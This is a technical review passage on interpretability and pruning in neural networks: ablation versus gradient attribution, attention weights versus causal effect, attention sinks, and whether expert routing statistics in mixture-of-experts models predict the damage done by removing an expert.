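| Measure | Substitutes | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 2 |
| Adding one when both are missing, each | 2 | 0 |
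| Shapley value, each | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 2 | −2 |

The second row of the table resembles a common experiment in which a researcher runs a model on an altered text and restores one component's original output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in some systems, restoring any one of several components flips the output, but removing any one of them does not.

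Restoring and removing components can also produce very different rankings in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads both ways, using outputs from an altered text as the replacement. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 in GPT-2 small when the altered text differed from the original only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, with an altered text less similar to the original, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Removal tended to miss the backup heads, while restoration missed heads that work only in combination with others.

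Removing more components doesn't always do more harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the right answer's margin by less than replacing those of only the 26 heads in the known circuit, so some of the other heads must have been reducing that margin once the circuit was gone.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, shows that removing components one at a time can badly understate their importance as a group. In small transformers trained to sort numbers, removing certain components individually reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio compares the joint drop with the average single drop rather than the sum of the single drops. If the effects added up,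 removing even two such components would reduce accuracy by 6.2 points, so the joint drop is at most about seven times the sum.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impossible to compute as the number of components grows, because every subset must be tested. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, and a layer with 384 experts has about 10¹¹⁵. Researchers can estimate the values by removing components in random orders, but most of the systems they then test lack many components at once, and their behavior may reveal little about the intact system.

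A method that takes less computation is to remove a known group and see which other components become more important. Gong and colleagues did this for every remaining head in GPT-2 small after removing the name movers. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on knowing which components to remove first.

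Substitutes also make lists of "necessary" components partly arbitrary. A search that deletes every component whose removal does little harm to performance will delete the first of two substitutes it tests and keep the second, because removing both would hurt performance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search 75 times on five models that had to copy a sequence of tokens, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each search. The resulting circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on common and rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance.

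### Gradients as a cheap stand-in for removal

Ablation requires a separate run for every component, so researchers often use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which a performance measure M changes with small changes in a component's output a, and one backward pass computes it for every component. If removing a component would change a by δ, the estimated effect is the gradient times δ, while the real effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). The estimate is exact only if M changes at a constant rate from a to a + δ.

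*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the curve f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. At x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034, so the gradient-based estimate is that reducing x to 0 would lower f by 0.034. The actual drop is 0.993, about 30 times as much. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original value and its replacement, but this takes more computation.

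Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing components in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the full range of effects. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its gradient. The main cause of these errors was how the rest of the network responded to the change, which a researcher can't see from the component alone. The gradient method still found 19 of the 20 most important heads on that task, so it can be useful for making a shortlist.

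Ye used a cruder measure, the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, which ignores the direction in which removal would change the output. Its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.72 for models that reversed sequences but only 0.27 for models that sorted them. Gradients can also become uninformative late in training because they are close to zero when a model fits its data well. In small models that had finished training, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that gradient estimates tended to rank components in the opposite order to their measured effects.

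A gradient estimate of a removal's effect also has to assume the same replacement that the removal uses. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this on a model of a fruit fly's visual system. Estimates for setting connections to zero agreed closely with the measured effects, with a score of 0.90. The same estimates scored 0.19 against the effects of replacing the connections' signals with averages, while estimates that assumed averages scored 0.88.

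### Questions to ask about a claim of dependence

To interpret a claim that a system depends on a component, readers need to know how the researchers removed it, what they replaced it with, which behaviour they measured, and whether they removed it alone or with others. These details can explain results that seem to conflict. Engmann and colleagues did little harm when they removed most of the active experts in OLMoE's early layers. Liu and colleagues destroyed a Qwen3 model's coding ability by deleting a quarter of its experts. Besides using different models, Engmann and colleagues removed experts from one layer at a time and measured next-token loss, while Liu and colleagues deleted experts permanently and tested whether the model could write working programs.

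Giving an agent a read-only version of a tool tests whether the agent needs to make changes with the tool, but not whether it needs the tool at all. A judge model's estimate of how a team of agents would perform without one of its members is a prediction, because nobody has removed that agent.

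## Attention weight and the effect of attention heads

The first well-known dispute over a usage number in language models concerned attention weights. Researchers often printed a text with the heavily weighted words shaded dark, implying that those words had produced the model's answer. In 2019 two groups tested whether this was true and reached different conclusions.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classified film reviews, news articles and medical records or answered questions about short texts. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and give each word a vector. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of those vectors. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance,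 and very different weights should change the prediction.

To check whether attention reflects each word's effect on the prediction, researchers removed one word at a time, recorded how far the prediction moved, and compared this ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.30, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.05 in one class and 0.14 in the other. Rankings by gradient also agreed only modestly with attention, although they usually agreed much better with rankings by removal.

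The result depended on the network below the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from about 0.42 to 0.81 on a task about types of anemia. In an LSTM, the vector at the word "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight at that position doesn't show that the word itself matters. The later layers of a transformer also mix information between positions.

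They then tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and separately searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model's probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was records of patients the model classified as diabetic, probably because those predictions depended on a few highly indicative words.

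In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence of weak agreement but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the model that normally computes them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it is not surprising that another weighting of 179 vectors gives the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair alternative would be a complete model trained to make the same predictions across a whole dataset while attending to different words.

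On film reviews, one rival model trained to distribute its attention differently matched the original model's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902), although its attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Rival explanations therefore exist, but for the same amount of change in predictions, they were less extreme than the overwritten weights had suggested.

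Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from another model whose weights were very different from the original's. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter in general. In two news tasks, however, the original kind of model scored almost as well when it had to weight all words equally (0.960 instead of 0.964 in one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets because attention can't explain much about a model that performs almost as well without it.

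In these models, a word's attention weight was thus a weak guide to the effect of removing it, and several weightings could produce the same prediction, but the learned weights were not arbitrary. Both papers studied small recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, so their results are weak evidence about current models with hundreds or thousands of heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites the dispute as one reason researchers moved from inspecting attention maps to intervening on heads. It also describes a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, in which removing heavily weighted tokens often had little effect and removing lightly weighted ones sometimes caused complete failures.

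### Weight times value

In a transformer, part of the gap between weight and effect follows directly from how a head computes its output. At a given position, a head adds

Σ aⱼ·(vⱼW_O), summed over tokens j,

to the running vector, with attention weights aⱼ and value vectors vⱼ as before. The matrix W_O converts the head's output into the format of the running vector. An attention map shows only aⱼ.

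Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has a weight of 0.9, but its converted value vector has a length of only 0.1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.09. The second has a weight of 0.1 and a converted value vector of length 5, so it contributes a vector of length 0.5. The second token's contribution is more than five times as large as the first's, although it receives one ninth of the weight.

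Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product of the attention weight and the converted value vector, ‖aⱼ·(vⱼW_O)‖. They applied this to BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the special token that separates two passages. Measured by the length of the product, these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator token, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the converted value vector was −0.69, so heads tended to put their largest weights on it where that vector was shortest. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

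BERT's value vectors also reduced the influence of common words. Rarer words had longer converted value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. Attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06), so an attention map would not show this effect.

The correction resembles REAP's correction for experts, which multiplies the routing weight by the size of the expert's output. Researchers still use it for attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores each token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector, then multiplies the result by the measured effect of patching the head. The patching factor is necessary because length doesn't measure direction. Two tokens may contribute vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions and cancel out, or a head may write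 a long vector that no later layer uses.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't switch off by giving every token a weight of zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At most positions there is no apostrophe, and the head puts its weight on the first token, usually a special marker that opens every text. That token, called an attention sink, has the shortest value vector, so the head's output is close to zero. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add an average of all the value vectors to the running vector and blur the information already there.

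The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every position in the text can attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how it attracts so much weight. Its key vector is short, which would normally mean a low score, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which more than compensates.

An attention head can give one token nearly all its weight and still produce very little output. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens, and the first token's score is 12 higher than each of the others. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, gives the first token a weight of e¹²/(e¹² + 999), or about 0.994. If that token's value vector has a length of 0.01 and the others have a length of 1, the head's output can't be longer than about 0.016. With evenly spread weights, it could have a length of almost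 1.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers need attention sinks for one kind of task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. In a single attention layer, as the error approaches zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position without a trigger. The layer can't shrink the other tokens' value vectors to zero instead, because it needs them for the average when the trigger comes. In deeper models, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, as in a variant called ReLU attention, the model can solve the task without any sink. Some other designs, such as gated attention, also have no sinks.

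Sinks take up a large share of attention in big models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put, on average, at least 80 percent of their weight on the first token. In the 405-billion-parameter model, 78 percent did. They argue that sinks keep a deep network from mixing its tokens too much. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbed the vectors of other tokens much more after they removed the opening marker.

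Most of Llama's attention goes to a marker that is the same in every text, so attention mass is a poor sign of what its answers are about. Yet the model may depend heavily on that marker. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place and then left it out at test time. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 130.

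The made-up head shows why a token that contributes almost nothing can matter so much. Deleting the first token while keeping the other scores the same spreads all of the weight over the remaining 999 tokens, and each gets about 164 times as much as before. The head then writes its blurred average at every position where it should have written nothing. Setting the first token's value vector to zero while keeping its weight changes the output by at most 0.01. The two methods give opposite answers because deletion tests whether the head depends on having somewhere to put its weight, while zeroing the value vector tests whether it depends on the token's content.

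The special marker isn't essential in every model. In models that Barbero and colleagues trained without fixing a marker in the first position, leaving it out at test time changed the loss by only 0.01, and the first ordinary token became the sink. Sinks also matter less in some other kinds of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over many steps rather than writing from left to right, lose little when researchers mask their strongest sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the attention a token receives doesn't reliably predict whether a diffusion model needs it for semantic alignment.

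Even a model that needs a sink may need only one of its heavily attended tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examined models that process text, sound and video together, and used two criteria to identify sinks. All four scores on an audio-visual benchmark fell to zero when the vector dimensions associated with sinks were disabled at the one token that met the criterion for language models. The scores stayed close to normal when the same was done at a random token that met only the looser criterion for vision models.

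*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that H2O and SnapKV, two methods for saving memory during long conversations, keep the tokens that have accumulated the most attention and so assume that attention mass tracks importance. This rule correctly keeps the first token, though not because that token carries important information about the text. Among other tokens, it can keep one with a large weight and little content while discarding one that contributes more.

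### Heads that add little

If a head puts most of its attention weight on a sink, the model may not depend on the head even though the model depends on the sink. In 2019, Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues pruned heads from transformer translation models and found that many could be removed with little loss in performance. This doesn't show that the removed heads had no effect, since the remaining heads may have compensated for them.

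Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared ways to find heads that contribute little. They tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head in six ways, including the average weight it put on the first token, how concentrated its attention was, the length of its value vectors and the length of its output. Each score also had a version relative to the other heads in the same layer, making twelve in all. For each input, they set the outputs of the least active heads to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

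With the best of the other scores for each model, an average of 12.2 percent of the heads could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original. With first-token weight, the average was only 4.6 percent. The most reliable score was the length of a head's output relative to the layer average, which identified the most removable heads in eight of the 14 models. On two other multiple-choice benchmarks, the best other scores also allowed more heads to be zeroed than first-token weight did, with averages of 21.4 against 10.0 percent on one and 14.5 against 6.9 percent on the other.

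The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets the best of eleven scores, chosen for each model after seeing the results, against a single score. In three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list both, relative output length found 8.6 percent on average and first-token weight found 2.6 percent, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best score for each model. But first-token weight was the best score on MMLU for three models, including the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, where it found 11.0 percent.

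Some of the poor results for first-token weight occurred because it measured the wrong token. OLMo 2 models often use a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. In one OLMo 2 model, first-token weight identified 1.5 percent of heads, while relative output length identified 19.5 percent. A score that measured how concentrated attention was, regardless of the token, should have avoided this problem, but it was not the best for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

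These heads were inactive on particular inputs, so the model may still need them on others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on program code and dormant on encyclopedia text. Ablating that head on encyclopedia text alone would have made it look useless. The study also covered only single passes over multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that one wrongly zeroed head could ruin the rest of a longer generated answer.

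Removing heads permanently is a harder test. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. MMLU accuracy consistently stayed almost the same when they removed a head that put a lot of weight on the first token. Removing heads that put little weight on that token had widely varying effects, and sometimes lowered accuracy. High weight on the first token was therefore good evidence that a model could do without a head, especially in the deeper layers, but low weight was poor evidence that the model needed it.

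The researchers then pruned the heads with the highest first-token weights together. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Wanda-SP, an established method that selects components using weights and activations, lowered it to 0.594. Performance fell more on tasks that required longer answers. After the same cut, Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 0.861 to 0.317, which was still better than Wanda-SP's 0.188. Heads that each seemed dispensable on MMLU could not all be removed together without hurting performance on a task that required several steps of reasoning.

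Researchers who remove a head must also make sure they remove only that head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a mistake in existing code, which zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output. By then W_O has already combined all the heads, so each number in the slice contains contributions from every head, and the test doesn't isolate any of them. The correct place to intervene is before W_O, where each head's output is still separate.

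### Comparing attention with ablation, head by head

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared attention with measured effects in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On one dataset, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22 each, but only one had a large effect when removed.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tested a larger sample, all 448 heads of a model whose input contains marker tokens, each with a name and a description. For each head, it compared the amount of attention from the markers to their own names with the drop in a measure of the names' effect when the head's output was replaced with its average. The rank correlation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11, so attention provided essentially no information about which heads mattered. *Deneb-Vritra* still calls attention mass a fair guide to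 which layers matter, so a researcher could use it to choose layers and then run ablations to find the heads within them.

Attention can also be informative at a coarse level for input positions. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. Its inputs are coefficients indexed by whole numbers. The coefficients with prime indices received most of the attention and were the most important as a group. Within that group, however, coefficients 11 and 13 received the most attention, but in patching experiments coefficient 31 had the largest effect despite receiving almost no attention, and coefficient 11 wasn't among the top ten.

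### Attention over earlier layers

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the running vector with a fixed weight of 1. Attention Residuals, introduced in 2026, replaces this sum with an attention-weighted average of earlier states, and the model learns the weights. A version called Block Attention Residuals groups layers into blocks to save memory. The weights show how much each layer draws from each earlier stage, but reading the flow of information directly from them may be misleading.

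Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this in a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each of the 200 prompts listed pairs, such as names and colours, and asked for the item paired with one of the names. Javadov divided the earlier states into four sources: the original token embedding, older completed blocks, the most recently completed block, and the current block. He removed a source by setting its weight to zero and scaling up the others to keep the total at 1, then measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

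The control was an ordinary model of the same size, loaded into the new design with fixed weights that didn't depend on the input. The current block received 84 percent of the weight. Removing it lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other source changed the log-probability by at most 0.02. Weight and effect agreed here, but mainly because the fixed schedule gave the other sources very little weight. Even so, removing the current block lowered the log-probability by 2.64 in the attention layers and 8.82 in the feed-forward layers, although the weights were identical for both.

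The model that had learned its weights gave a more complicated picture.

| Source | Weight, attention layers | Drop when removed | Weight, feed-forward layers | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Most recently completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

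Javadov reports that the source with the largest weight was never the one with the largest causal effect. The clearest example is the token embedding. Its weight was nearly the same in the two kinds of layer, but removing it did 49 times as much damage in the feed-forward layers. In those layers, its effect was also five times that of the current block, although it had less than half the current block's weight.

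In the same results, the weights were also useful for making a shortlist. Of the eight combinations of source and layer type, the four with the largest weights also had the largest effects. Removing any of these lowered the log-probability by more than 1, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 0.13. The rank correlation between weight and effect across all eight is 0.74. Javadov highlights the most recently completed block as a source with appreciable weight and no detectable effect, but its weight was among the smallest in the table.

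Some of the mismatch may come from averaging the weights. Javadov measured them at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged them over all depths, but almost all of the effect of removing the embedding came from the first third of the feed-forward layers. The earliest layers can draw only on the embedding and the current block, so removing one leaves them with only the other, and the error carries into every later layer. Weights recorded separately for each depth might have predicted the effects better. The results also come from a single trained model that answered only 54 percent of the four-choice questions correctly.

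## How well expert selection rates predict the effect of removing an expert

Since at least 2022, engineers have used routing statistics to choose which experts to delete, so there is more evidence about the effects of acting on usage data for experts than for attention. They rank the experts by a routing statistic, delete the lowest-ranked ones, and usually retrain the smaller model briefly so that the router and the remaining experts can adjust.

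According to Lasby and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model fine-tuned for a single task could still do that task well after losing all but one of its experts, which were removed step by step based on routing weight. In 2023 Koishekenov and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of a model's experts without retraining it. In 2024 two groups reported that more elaborate ways of choosing which experts to remove clearly beat selection frequency alone, so the weakness of selection frequency has been known for some time.

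Retraining makes these successes hard to interpret, because it can repair the damage from a poor choice. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, cut Mixtral-8×7B from eight experts per layer to two. When they chose experts by the size of their output and deleted all six per layer at once, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 30.6. When they deleted one per layer at a time and retrained after each round, it rose only to 13.1, with about a million tokens of retraining. A pruned model that works well after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original model didn't need the deleted experts.

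### An audit of four routing statistics

Engmann and colleagues left out the retraining and tested whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert at a single token. They used three open models: OLMoE-1B-7B (which activates 8 of 64 experts per token), Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (4 of 60), and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64). The last two also have shared experts, which the researchers left in place. For each non-shared expert, they calculated the selection frequency, output size, average routing weight when selected, and standard deviation of activations.

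They chose five layers in each model, spread from the first expert layer to the last. Four statistics in five layers of three models make 60 combinations, or cells. For each cell they sampled 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, removed the highest-ranked one and recorded the rise in loss. They then restored it, removed the lowest-ranked one and recorded the rise again. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more harm. They summarised the differences as Cohen's d,

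d = mean of (ΔL_high − ΔL_low) / standard deviation of (ΔL_high − ΔL_low).

If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more harm at about 58 percent of the tokens, compared with 50 percent for a useless statistic.

With 20 cells per model, an average of one would have a p-value below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore required a p-value below 0.0025 in a paired t-test, as well as agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so is less affected by a few extreme tokens. No cell met both requirements, and d was below 0.23 in all 60.

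As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the test using each expert's routing weight at the token being tested, instead of an average over the whole text. They found an effect only in the last layer of OLMoE, where d was 0.231 (p = 0.0013, 95% CI 0.09 to 0.37). In the other two models, d never exceeded 0.124. The control can't guide pruning, because a token's routing weights aren't known until the model has processed that token. They use it to argue that 200 positions were enough to detect a real effect.

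The table summarises the 15 cells for each statistic and the 15 for the control.

| Statistic | Average d | Cells with d above zero | Lowest and highest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 0.03 | 10 of 15 | −0.131, 0.163 |
| Size of output | 0.06 | 14 of 15 | −0.095, 0.157 |
| Average routing weight | 0.01 | 8 of 15 | −0.095, 0.129 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 0.06 | 12 of 15 | −0.098, 0.222 |
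| Control: routing weight at the token | 0.08 | 13 of 15 | −0.114, 0.231 |

Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for output size. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be if the statistics had no predictive value. But if each sign were a coin flip, 14 or more positive results out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The cells aren't fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern looks more like a weak effect than no effect. Selection frequency and average routing weight show much less of a pattern.

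The control is also less convincing than it first appears. Its average effect is hardly larger than the one for output size. Its only success, at OLMoE's last layer, had a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, above the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. The largest effect among the 60 cells was 0.222, for the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer. It passed its t-test with a p-value of 0.002, but the researchers classed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The same rule would have ruled out the control's success. An abstract by Engmann and colleagues on the conference website gives 0.17 as the upper limit for all 60 cells, which is true of every cell except the one at 0.222.

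With 200 positions per cell, the confidence intervals extend about 0.14 either side of each estimate. A statistic with a true d of 0.2 would pass the corrected t-test only about 40 percent of the time. The audit therefore rules out strong token-level predictors but not modest ones. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect.

### Removing seven of eight active experts

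Engineers prune models successfully using these statistics, which is puzzling if the statistics don't show which experts matter. Engmann and colleagues propose that almost any choice of experts to remove is harmless in these models. Their evidence is the OLMoE experiment mentioned earlier, in which they removed up to seven of a token's eight active experts from one layer at a time, starting with those with the largest routing weights. The table gives the average rise in loss over 500 token positions, in nats.

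| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing seven experts raised the loss only a little in the five earlier layers, even though the remaining expert was the one with the smallest routing weight. In layer 15, removing one expert raised the loss about as much as removing seven from layer 9, and each further removal raised it more. Layer 15 is OLMoE's last, so no later layer can compensate for a missing expert. Its experts also change the running vector far more. Removing one expert there shifted the vector by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.004 in layer 0.

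In the early layers, removing experts harms some tokens more than the average suggests. With seven experts missing from layer 9, the probability of the right token fell by at least half (0.709 nats or more) for the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens. Small losses may also accumulate, because pruning removes experts from every layer at once. If the losses added up, removing seven active experts from each of the six layers would raise the loss by 0.70 nats and double the perplexity. The researchers never removed experts from two layers together, so they didn't test whether the losses add up.

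In Mixtral-8×7B, the damage from removing experts depends on which ones are removed. Jaiswal and colleagues removed half of the experts from the instruction-tuned version, with retraining. Perplexity rose from 7.82 to 9.99 when they chose the experts with the smallest outputs and to 13.71 when they chose at random. Choosing at random increased loss by 0.56 nats, more than twice the 0.24 nats from choosing by output size.

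Choosing experts at random can also work well by luck. When Jaiswal and colleagues removed one random expert from each layer of the base version without retraining, perplexity was 11.25 in one test and 7.94 in another, compared with 7.44 for the full model. The tests used different pruning schedules, but these are identical for the first expert removed, so the difference probably came from which experts were drawn. Choosing by output size gave 7.95 and 7.90. Most experts in Mixtral may be dispensable one at a time, except for a few that a good criterion avoids removing.

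Engmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with more redundancy than Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts for each token, and leave Mixtral as an open question. Several of the models that Lasby and colleagues pruned activate an even smaller share of their experts than the audited models do, and the criterion for choosing which experts to remove often made a large difference in them. In OLMoE itself, Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the model's coding ability by deleting the quarter of the experts with the weakest outputs. The claim that almost any choice of experts to remove is harmless is therefore unlikely to hold across a whole model, although it may hold for average loss on encyclopedia text in a single early layer.

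### Harm per use and total harm

The audit also tested a narrower claim than the one frequency pruning relies on. The total effect of removing an expert (D) is its selection frequency (p) times the harm per use (c), or D = p × c. Engmann and colleagues compared only experts already active at the same token, which removes p from the comparison.

Suppose the router sends 30 percent of tokens to expert A and 3 percent to expert B, and removing either raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each token that uses it. At any token where both are active, removing A and removing B are equally harmful, so the audit would find that selection frequency does not predict the harm. But removing A from the model entirely would raise the average loss by 0.006 nats per token, ten times as much as removing B.

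The audit's result for selection frequency therefore suggests that removing a busy expert does about as much harm per use as removing a rarely used one. The earlier formula for the correlation between usage and dependence is based on the same assumption, and it gives 0.60 for OLMoE if harm per use has a spread of 1. The audit's result is thus consistent with a moderately strong relationship between usage and total dependence. The audit is a fairer test of output size and average routing weight than of selection frequency, because those two measures are meant to estimate harm per use.

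Engmann and colleagues also compared whole experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. Across the 60 experts in a layer, routing weight had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 with the shift in the layer's output when the expert was removed. This is partly automatic, because the shift equals the routing weight times the length of the expert's output. The shift had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.39 with their measure of the expert's importance to the model's output scores in four of the five layers, but only 0.08 in the first. In OLMoE, the shift correlated strongly with importance only in the last layer. Routers thus give larger weights to experts that change the layer's output more, but that change often has little effect on the prediction.

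All three models in the audit are small by current standards, with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. The test text was encyclopedia articles, which contain little code or arithmetic, so the audit could have missed experts that a model needs for those tasks.

### Pruning criteria compared

Comparisons of pruned models test total harm directly, because the deleted experts are missing for every token. Most of the criteria compared for choosing which experts to delete come from observing normal runs. *MoE Pathfinder* (Yang, Tian and Song, 2025) contrasts these with criteria based on perturbation, which can require many extra runs. Its method includes a score for how closely each expert, working alone, can reproduce the output of its whole layer. This score measures whether an expert is sufficient rather than necessary, so two experts that could replace each other would both score high.

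Lasby and colleagues compared selection frequency with two scores that include the size of an expert's output. One is the activation norm, which Jaiswal and colleagues define as a total over all the tokens an expert receives, so experts that are selected more often tend to score higher. The other is REAP, which averages over those tokens and so removes the effect of selection frequency. None of the models was retrained. In the table, "software repair" is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests in code repositories.

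| Model and test | Experts removed | Full model | Frequency | Activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 50% | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 25% | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.665 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 50% | 0.882 | 0.613 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, software repair | 25% | 0.540 | 0.378 | 0.534 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, software repair | 50% | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
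| Kimi-K2, software repair | 25% | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.562 | 0.580 |

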